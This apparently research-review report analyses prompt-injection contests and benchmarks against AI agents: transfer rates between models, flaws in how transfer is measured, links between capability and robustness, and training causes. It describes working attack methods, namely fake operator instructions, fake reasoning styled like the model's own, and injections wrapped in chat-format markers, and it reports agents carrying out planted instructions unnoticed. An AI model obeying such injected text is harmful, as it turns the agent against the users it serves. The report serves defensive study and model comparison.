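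A model can be hard to hijack because it is a weak agent. Llama 4 Maverick had the second lowest attack success rate, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when not under attack. An agent that struggles to navigate a website may never reach the planted button, or may fail to click it. Maverick's low rate is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the attacks, and a company would gain little by choosing it for safety.

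The TRAP paper concludes that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. This approach suits someone who wants one text that works on many unknown agents, such as a message planted on a public web page, but it is a poor choice for someone with a single weak target. At IPI Arena rates, 200 attempts would produce about one successful attack on Opus, compared with about 17 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

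### Using the differences to choose a model

CAISI reports that models in the IPI Arena "differed sharply" in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not uniformly safer. It concludes from this that contests and comparative tests can help users judge the risks of the models they might adopt.

The agency had reached a similar view in an earlier evaluation, which found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. Attackers could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. The IPI Arena results don't show a consistent split by country, though. A Google model was the easiest to break in the contest, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was one of the two weakest in the replay.

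Large differences between developers had already appeared in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Fredrikson attributed this to the money and attention those companies had spent on protecting their models. Skilled contestants could still usually break those companies' models within about a day.

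A buyer can rely on the comparison between models more than on the attack rates, which are not forecasts of real attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate matters for agents that read thousands of outside documents a day. Choosing Opus over Gemini 2.5 Pro would have stopped most of the attacks in the replay, but a company that then gave its agent unsupervised access to customer records would still have taken a serious risk.

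### Later rounds

All the models in the IPI Arena have newer successors, and Dziemian and colleagues promised to try to update their results every quarter. The next round was held in early 2026. That July, Anthropic published some of the results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document on testing that it publishes with a new model. The round had 28 new scenarios, all involving harm that would be hard to undo, such as leaking private data or sending money. The organisers kept 1,130 successful attacks that transferred well between models.

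Anthropic reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This is strong evidence that models differ substantially in how exposed they are. Even attacks chosen because they transferred well were more than 20 times as likely to succeed on GPT-5.6 Luna as on Claude Opus 5. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The developer doesn't fully predict a model's vulnerability, since Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol and both are versions of GPT-5.6.

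The figures come from Anthropic, whose models did best. The test conditions probably did not favour its models, since Anthropic ran them without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also gives a figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that it isn't comparable, because that model was in the contest that produced the attacks.

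Anthropic also stopped reporting results on the attacks from the ART challenge, which people wrote against the models of early 2025, because its models had resisted nearly all of them for several releases. The attacks had become too weak to show differences between new Claude models. This fits the view that attacks carry over mainly from strong models to weak ones, if newer models are treated as stronger, although developers may also have trained on attacks like those in the contest.

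However, other tests in the same document show that the ranking of models by robustness depends on the type of attack. Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 against the replayed contest attacks. But in a test of web-browsing agents without added safeguards, attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and only 0.93% on Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attempts succeeded on either model.

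A reversal that large makes it hard to rank models from strong to weak on a single scale. If Mythos 5 is the stronger model against one set of attacks and the weaker against another, nobody can predict which way attacks will transfer without knowing the setting. A company choosing a model for a browsing agent should therefore look for results from browsing agents.

Models also improve quickly, so comparisons soon go out of date. In a coding test, an automated attacker developed on earlier models succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, but in 0.56% on Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card.

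In more recent contests, attacks still succeeded more often against some models than others. In a Gray Swan contest with 24 models, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from the IPI Arena.

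Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which Gray Swan opened in October 2026 when it relaunched the Arena, is the contest most likely to test the one-sided pattern again. According to Kahn, it offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan does not appear to have published transfer results from it by early December. Any comparison with the IPI Arena will need care. Fredrikson told Kahn that models on the public site now run with their guardrails on, whereas the IPI Arena organisers had asked companies to switch their filters off.

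## The view that competition data measures transfer poorly

A company choosing an AI model might want to know how often an attack that a person wrote for one model works on the first try against another. The published transfer rates overstate this in some cases and understate it in others because of how the organisers collected and replayed the attacks. The organisers raised most of these problems themselves.

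### Attacks that moved between models during the contest

A transfer matrix lists each attack under the model it broke, which may not be the model its author developed it on. IPI Arena contestants could switch models at any time, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that adapting attacks from one model for another may have raised measured transfer.

The prizes probably encouraged participants to reuse attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the ART challenge paid partly for the total number of successful breaks, so an attack that worked on one model was worth trying on the other 21.

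The IPI Arena team removed duplicates only if the text, the model and the scenario were all the same. A text that broke both Claude Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen could therefore appear in the sample once under each model, and each copy would probably succeed on the other model. The matrix suggests that this rarely happened with Opus and Qwen. The 276 Qwen attacks had a success rate of 0% on Opus, whereas attacks that had broken Opus worked on it again at least half the time. If more than a few of the Qwen attacks had also broken Opus, some would have worked when tested on it again. The matrix would not show whether contestants rewrote Qwen attacks to break Opus, because the original versions would still fail on Opus.

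OpenAI's o3 entered the ART challenge late, which the organisers say may have inflated its attack success rate. The late entry may also have inflated measured transfer from o3 to other models, because contestants already had attacks that worked on those models. Some of the attacks that broke o3 had probably broken the other models first.

Replays of multi-message ART attacks kept the source model's earlier replies. If the source model had already begun to comply, the new model received a conversation in which it seemed to have agreed already. This probably also raises measured transfer, though only in the ART replay.

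### A few people wrote many of the attacks

Fifty people produced most of the activity in the IPI Arena, and four of the five groups of universal attacks came from one person each. Those four people wrote 98 of the 117 attacks in the groups, and nine people wrote the other 19.

This doesn't push transfer in a known direction, but it makes the rates less certain. Attacks by the same person tend to share tricks and phrasing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem:

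*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *m* is the number each person wrote, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of attacks by the same person, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose four people wrote the 44 Opus attacks, 11 each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The 44 attacks then give as much information as 11 independent ones, and the margin of error on a transfer rate near 50% grows from about 15 percentage points to about 30.

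Concentration also weakens one argument that models share weaknesses. One person using a template on nine models shows only that the template works widely, whereas nine people independently finding it on nine models would also suggest that the weakness was easy to find. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even when several people use similar templates, they may have started from the same well-known techniques.

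### Collections that repeat the same trick

Collections of machine-written attacks can be repetitive too. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that AI agents retrained on a larger collection of successful attacks had become easier to hijack than agents retrained on a smaller one. In the underlying study, *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

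The team retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that were not in their training data. Against whichever kind worked best, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of the tasks, and the other copy failed on 27.5%.

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Rewarding a tool for every success does little to push it toward a second trick once the first one works. To test this, the team had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then used a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. They scored how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

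The score should have kept rising if the tools had kept finding new techniques that the separate attacks also used. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds. The team's own tool, which gets an extra reward for new techniques, reached about 0.6.

The evidence that the collections were repetitive is stronger than the evidence that the larger one produced a worse defence. As Zorz notes, the main comparison is 19 hijacked tasks with the larger collection against 11 with the smaller, out of 40 chosen because simple attacks had already hijacked them on the unprotected model. He and his colleagues ran three other comparisons, using a second model and a second training method, and found gaps of only one or two tasks, one of which favoured the larger collection. For the second model, the two collections were also nearly the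 same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks).

Contestants may behave differently from these tools, but they have a similar incentive to reuse whatever wins prizes. Repetition moves a pooled transfer rate towards the rate for the most repeated templates. Contestants presumably repeat templates that work on many models, so repetition probably raises the pooled rate.

The same research suggests that the contests may have undercounted universal attacks. Both teams looked for them by comparing the full text of each attack. He et al. argue that this gives too much weight to details of the task, such as email addresses and account numbers, so two attacks can use the same trick and still look unrelated.

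### One replay per attack

Many IPI Arena attacks failed when rerun on the model they had first broken, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a single run per model can be unreliable.

Running each attack once is enough to estimate the average success rate across many attacks. But a single run doesn't reliably show how well a particular attack works, and it understates the danger from someone who can send the same text repeatedly. If an attack has a 30% chance of working each time, one replay will usually fail, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten emails with the same text will succeed.

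*The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, proposes a much stricter standard, under which an attack counts as successful only if it works in all of *k* trials. With three trials, the attack in the example would pass about 3% of the time. The paper applies this rule both when collecting attacks and when testing them. In a transfer study, a stricter rule for collecting attacks would remove those that had worked once by luck, which would probably raise the transfer rate. A stricter rule for testing attacks on other models would lower it.

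The right standard depends on the attacker. Someone with one chance to reach a particular executive needs a reliable attack, while someone emailing 10,000 people can use one that usually fails.

### Too many attacks from weak models

Gemini 2.5 Pro's attacks count almost eight times as much as Opus's in any pooled rate from the replay because the sample has far more of them. This is clearest in the result for Opus, where about 67 attacks succeeded.

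| Attacks that first broke | Number in the sample | Successes on Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 18 |
| The other 11 models | 2,485 | At most about 27 |

Attacks that had already worked on Opus make up at least a third of the successes, and would make up two-thirds if all 44 had worked again. Including them raises a figure that many readers will take as a measure of transfer from other models. The many attacks that first worked on weaker models lower it, because they rarely work on Opus.

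Giving each source model equal weight changes the result considerably. The average success rate on Opus is then at least 5%, even if attacks from the eight models with no published minimum never worked:

(50% + 12% + 1% + 1% + 1%) / 13 = 5%

The five percentages are the lowest possible rates for attacks from Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Opus's rate in the same replay is therefore 2.5% as published, at most 1.7% without its own attacks, and at least 5% with equal weights. Opus is still far more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate is 45%, but a claim that one model is "twice as robust" as another could easily depend on the method.

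Weighting also affects the rates for less robust target models. Attacks from robust models tend to work on these targets more often, but the sample contains few such attacks, so equal weights would probably raise these rates too.

### Attackers who change the text

A replay tests only whether an attack works unchanged, but real attackers can revise a text that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

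The study included a contest in which more than 500 participants wrote indirect prompt injections for simulated office and travel tasks. The team could compare the contestants with other attackers in 29 cases, each a particular combination of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Cases broken (of 29) |
|---|---|
| A fixed, ready-made text | None |
| An automated search with up to 800 attempts | 69% |
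| The best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All contestants together | 100% |

The comparison favors the contestants as a group, because hundreds of people could try each case while the search was run only once. Two other contestants who tried all 29 cases did worse than the search. The fixed text was a stock template, not an attack that had already broken another model, so replayed contest attacks would probably score above zero.

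Replaying attacks unchanged understates what a determined attacker can do with someone else's attack, because a low replay rate can simply mean that nobody has adjusted the attack yet. In a test of GPT-5 mini with no added defence, a fixed attack text never worked, but an automated search succeeded 75% of the time. In the IPI Arena, fewer than 2% of the attacks from other models worked on Opus, yet contestants who could keep revising their texts broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

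The contest run by Nasr and colleagues also shows how unstable success rates can be. The organisers offered the same task with and without PromptGuard, a filter that blocks suspicious text. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. The filter should not make a model easier to hijack, so the difference probably comes from who attempted each version and what they had already learned.

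### The same model in a different program

In the replays, only the model changed. A company that switches model suppliers will often also change the agent program, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the program matters by itself.

They first ran their attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program in which the model types one command at a time. They then repeated attacks that had worked, with the same model and task, in two commercial coding programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which give the model a set of separate tools.

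| New program | Model | Attacks repeated | Still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 35.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 18.9% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 21.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 nano | 43 | 9.3% |

Overall, only 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) still worked. Some would have failed even if the program had not changed, because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded once. In a check against human reviewers, the language model that judged the results also missed 24 of 60 cases in which an agent had followed the injected instructions. But luck and judging errors alone probably can't explain a fall of more than three-quarters.

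The contest transfer rates therefore probably overstate how often a reused text would work against another company's product. The *LLMail-Inject* contest supports this, since its email attacks worked less often on a coding assistant than on an email assistant running on the same model. An attacker who knows which program the target uses could regain some of the lost success by rewriting the text.

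### What the organisers can say in reply

In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, model names were hidden, each model had a similar number of attackers, and the ranking was stable. This is some evidence that contestants didn't simply try harder against some models.

This evidence supports the ranking of models more than it supports the transfer rates. Hiding the models' names doesn't stop a contestant from noticing that one model is easy to attack, developing an attack there and moving on to a harder one. Having similar numbers of attackers for each model doesn't prevent this either if many of the attackers are the same people.

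The one-sided transfer in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* is a better reply to the worry about reuse, because nobody had adapted the attacks to any model.

### A contest designed to measure transfer

A contest could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning each contestant to one model for the whole event, as Bazinska and colleagues did in their game-based contest. An attack's source would then be clear, although contestants could still use techniques they had learned elsewhere. The organisers would replay the same number of attacks from each model, limit how many came from any one contestant, and run every attack several times on every model, including its source.

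Researchers could repeat runs on a sample of attacks without making the replay too large. Running 40 attacks from each of the 13 contest models ten times on each of the 15 models in the IPI Arena replay would take 78,000 runs, about twice the roughly 39,000 in the original replay. Running every attack ten times would have taken about 390,000, more than the number of attempts in the contest itself.

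Finding enough skilled contestants would be harder. If the IPI Arena's 50 most active contestants were divided evenly, each model would get about four, and a model could look robust only because its four were weak attackers. Attacks also rarely succeed against the most robust models, so the organisers would need to assign more people to those models to collect enough successful attacks.

This design would still miss attackers who revise their texts. To include them, the organisers could give contestants attacks that had failed on a new model and allow, say, 20 attempts to make each one work.

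## Does robustness rise with model size or capability?

On average, more capable models were somewhat harder to hijack in both Gray Swan competitions, but with many exceptions. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. They have good evidence that family matters, but they tested too few models to show that capability doesn't matter.

### How the competitions measured capability

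Both teams used scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Dziemian and colleagues took most of the scores from the research organisation Epoch AI.

GPQA doesn't test most of what matters for resisting prompt injection. Its questions contain no planted instructions, and the model doesn't have to identify who wrote each piece of text. A model could answer every question correctly and still follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

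GPQA doesn't measure model size either. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models such as Claude and GPT, so the competitions offer only a few hints about it. Open models, whose sizes are public, provide better evidence.

Most IPI Arena models also ran with step-by-step reasoning off, whereas published GPQA scores often come from models with it on. If the GPQA scores in this comparison do too, it relates most models' capability with reasoning on to their robustness with reasoning off.

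### A weak link in a small sample

In the ART challenge, transferred attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher GPQA scores, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* treats the trend as too inconsistent to rely on. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was much more vulnerable than o4-mini, though the two were about equally capable. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust.

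Neither example is decisive. OpenAI's o4-mini was tested only in the replay, so no contestant had tailored an attack to it. And size could help a model resist attacks even if a tenfold increase in size doesn't cut successful attacks tenfold.

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of *r* = −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success rates for their 13 models, so attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models. The value of *r* ranges from −1 (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line), with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in success rates that capability accounts for, here about 10%.

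The result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). If capability and robustness were unrelated, about 30% of samples of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this far from zero. That doesn't show that they are unrelated. A 95% confidence interval gives a better idea of what the data can rule out. The standard method converts *r* to a quantity *z*, whose margin of error depends only on the number of models, *n*:

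*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1 / √(*n* − 3)

For *r* = −0.31 and *n* = 13, *z* is −0.32 and its standard error is about 0.32. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to *r* gives an interval from −0.74 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible both with capability accounting for more than half of the variation in success rates (*r* = −0.74) and with more capable models being slightly easier to hijack (*r* = 0.29).

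A contest with 13 models could easily miss a fairly strong correlation. If the true correlation were −0.5, the result would be significant only about 40% of the time.

The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the 13 models as independent. They came from only nine developers, with three models from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon. Models from the same developer tend to be alike, so another one adds less information than a model from a new developer. In the extreme case where each developer counts only once, the interval for the same correlation would be −0.81 to 0.45.

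Gemini 2.5 Pro had both a high GPQA score and the highest attack success rate, which pulls the correlation towards zero, probably by a large amount.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.28 in INFUSE, their test of agents that work by typing commands. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their chart covers only 16 models, so the interval is wide, from −0.68 to 0.25. Pooling this result with the IPI Arena's, as if the two were independent, gives a correlation of about −0.29 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.11. The best guess is a modest link, but the interval includes zero, so there may be none.

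Some agents, such as Llama 4 Maverick in the TRAP benchmark, seem robust only because they are weak, which makes the link between capability and robustness harder to see. Across the benchmark's six models, the correlation between ordinary tasks completed and successful attacks is almost exactly zero. Without Maverick, it is −0.73. Neither figure is reliable with so few models, but the difference shows how much one weak agent can change the correlation.

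### Models from different developers

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks in the IPI Arena succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues use this pair to show that equally capable models can differ widely in robustness. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, though, because Kimi can't process images and so wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst.

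Results from 2026 show larger gaps. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) highlighted results from Gray Swan's early-2026 benchmark, reported in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Attackers with 15 attempts were ten times as likely to beat GPT-5.6 Sol as to beat Opus 5. Sol was the most capable version of GPT-5.6, so a lack of capability probably doesn't explain the gap.

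In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a larger version of the benchmark in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. This version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The comparison excludes models that were targets in the contests used to build the benchmark.

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
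| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Most models from other developers | 24–53% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was more robust than every other non-Anthropic model in the comparison, even though it belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line of models.

Both comparisons come from Anthropic, and other developers have sometimes published less detail. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card didn't show how success rates change over repeated attempts, and that Google's Gemini 3 card gave only relative improvements.

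A company choosing between developers should therefore give capability scores very little weight and look for direct tests of robustness.

### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

Capability predicted robustness better within the Claude family. In the IPI Arena, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, the most capable model, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable. Haiku was the least robust even though the organisers left its reasoning on and turned it off for the other two.

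The rule that most attacks had to stay hidden also widens this gap. When only harmful actions are counted, the rates are roughly 2.1% for Opus, 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku. The order is the same, but Haiku is about 1.5 times as vulnerable as Opus, rather than more than 2.5 times.

The same pattern appeared among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in the early-2026 benchmark, where Sol was the most capable and the most robust. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. But Lite is a cheaper tier from a newer generation and is probably the smaller model, so size doesn't explain its advantage.

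Nguyen and colleagues test the effect of model size more directly. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Family | Smaller model: attacks that worked | Larger model: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3B: 29.9% | 8B: 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B: 18.7% | 27B: 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B: 20.9% | 32B: 25.7% |

The larger model was more robust in the Llama and Gemma families but less robust in the Qwen family. The Llama comparison mixes versions, since the 3B model is from Llama 3.2 and the 8B model is from Llama 3.1. The Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 comparisons are cleaner, but they gave opposite results. Each of those four models faced more than 1,600 attacks, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

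Among OpenAI's models, the larger model was less robust by a wider margin. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried them out. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so a user who checked only the finished work might not notice the attack.

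Nguyen and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often against models that took more steps on ordinary tasks (*r* ≈ 0.50), possibly because those models read more planted text. However, they found no relationship between the number of steps and attack success when they compared runs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so that rate isn't evidence of robustness.

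Even among Claude models, the more capable model isn't always more robust. Anthropic's July card reports several tests comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, which is from a smaller and cheaper line of models.

| Test, with reasoning on and no added safeguards | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed contest attacks (success within 15 attempts) | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Computer use, automated attacker (each attempt) | 2.25% | 0.54% |
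| Coding, automated attacker (each attempt) | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Web browsing, professional red-teamers (each attempt) | 0.93% | 3.70% |

Opus did better in the first two tests and Sonnet in the last two. In the browsing test, attackers broke Opus in 11 of 129 scenarios and Sonnet in 9. The gap in success rate per attempt was wider, mainly because more of the repeated attempts against Opus worked in the scenarios where it was vulnerable.

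The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 in browsing, but the rate was also zero for Sonnet 5 with the same safeguards on. The result is therefore better evidence that the safeguards work than that the larger model is more robust.

Within a model family, a reasonable first guess is that the more capable model is more robust to replayed contest attacks. That guess is much less reliable when attackers tailor their texts to a particular kind of agent.

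### Step-by-step reasoning

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it acts. In the ART challenge, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't reason. Zou and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help unless the model uses it to guard against attacks.

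The result was more positive in the IPI Arena replay, where attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. The true benefit of reasoning may be larger, because contestants had attacked only the reasoning version, so the replay included attacks tailored to it. But Moonshot released the two versions as separate models, so differences in their training could also explain the gap.

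Anthropic's system cards allow a cleaner comparison, since they give results for the same model with reasoning on and off.

| Model and test | Attacks that worked, reasoning on | Attacks that worked, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 0.15% |
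| Claude Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 40.30% |

Reasoning more than halved the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in web browsing. For Sonnet 5, reasoning made little difference to one automated attacker's success rate but halved that of a stronger attacker. Operators can't assume that turning reasoning on will make an agent safer, and should test the agent in the mode they plan to use.

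The Sonnet 5 figures are from the September card, which corrected an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan had found that its "without thinking" runs for Claude 5 models had reasoning turned on because a default setting had changed.

### Newer models

Zou and colleagues plotted robustness against release date and saw only limited progress up to early 2025. Progress was much faster among some later models. In the September benchmark, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

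But progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but 41.9% against the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The newer model was also much better at ordinary tasks, completing 92.5% of them compared with 67.5% for the older model.

Comparisons over time are reliable only if the test stays the same. The figure for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, when Gray Swan used a larger set of attacks and changed the test conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers had a 33.6% chance of beating Opus 4.5 within ten attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Comparing that figure with the 2026 ones would greatly exaggerate Anthropic's progress.

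An older model sometimes answers requests sent to a newer one, because Anthropic's filters redirect some requests that look dangerous, such as those related to hacking, to Opus 4.8. In the September coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks worked in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those cases may have been easier because the filters had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous.

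A stronger attacker can also erase much of the apparent progress. Gray Swan trained a new version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. When no safeguards designed to detect prompt injection were in place, the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5, including requests that Opus 4.8 answered. It succeeded least often on the older, smaller Sonnet 5, at 19.47%.

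Newer models are therefore often, but not always, more robust than their predecessors, especially to attacks that were already known. Rankings can also change within months. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers moderately more capable than the previous version. In Gray Swan's November contest, which included jailbreaks, an OpenAI model had the lowest attack success rate.

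## Which shared training practices could explain transfer?

Neither Gray Swan competition tested why attacks transfer. The organisers compared finished models, which differ in data, size and safety training, among other things, and companies publish little about most of these differences. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that instruction-following training is a common cause. To test this, researchers would have to change one part of a model's training, keep the rest the same and measure transfer again.

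Researchers have run a few experiments of this kind, mostly on small open models, which they can retrain and inspect. Several of the experiments tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, so they offer only indirect evidence about the competitions.

### Instruction training and message formats

At first, a language model can only continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations, in which special markers show whether each message comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model learns to obey the operator and the user, to use tool output only as information, and to act on its own reasoning. An injection works when the model treats text from a web page or email as if it came from the operator, the user or the model itself.

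Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models seem to identify the source of a text largely by its style. They built a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity which source the model attributes each word to. They trained it on identical passages of web text placed between different markers, so it could learn only from the effect of the markers.

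They then marked real user messages as tool output. In four open models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba, the probe still put the average probability that the text came from a user at 76% to 88%. If the models had relied on the markers, the probe would have classified nearly all of this text as tool output.

The probe's readings also predicted which attacks would work. The team made 1,000 attempts to get an agent summarising a web page to upload a secret file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text.

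Fake reasoning worked similarly. The team added it to harmful requests sent to six OpenAI models that normally refuse nearly all such requests, and about 60% succeeded. Absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones, but rewording the reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

Operators' instructions probably sound similar in every developer's training data, so a good imitation could fool many models. This could explain much of the transfer seen in the competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the ART challenge, text posing as new instructions from the operator broke every model and produced every forbidden behaviour.

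Ye and colleagues wrote the fake reasoning to match each target model's style, and did not test whether text written for one company's model transferred to another's. Their results show that several models have the same kind of weakness, but not that one text exploits it in all of them.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested whether one text works on several models. They wrapped injections in one model's message format, including its markers, and tried them on other models. The table shows attack success rates in simulated banking, travel and workplace chat tasks.

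| Target model | Plain text | Target's own format | Most successful other format | Least successful other format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 47.0% (Kimi K2) | 15.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 10.8% (Qwen3) | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.5% (Qwen3) | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 3.3% (Llama 4) | 0.5% |
| Grok-2 | 6.2% | 19.3% | 6.7% (Qwen3) | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 19.0% | 11.6% (Qwen3) | 3.9% |

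All six models were vulnerable to fake markers, but each was most vulnerable to those in its own format. Markers in other formats tended to work better the more they resembled the target's. Attacks transferred fairly well between Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which have similar formats, but almost nothing written for another model worked on GLM-4.5.

Developers also seem to reuse formats across their models. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's format, but wrapping attacks in the format of its open model, gpt-oss, raised their success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. The Grok-2 format raised the rate on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Shared formats could therefore explain some of the transfer between models from the same developer.

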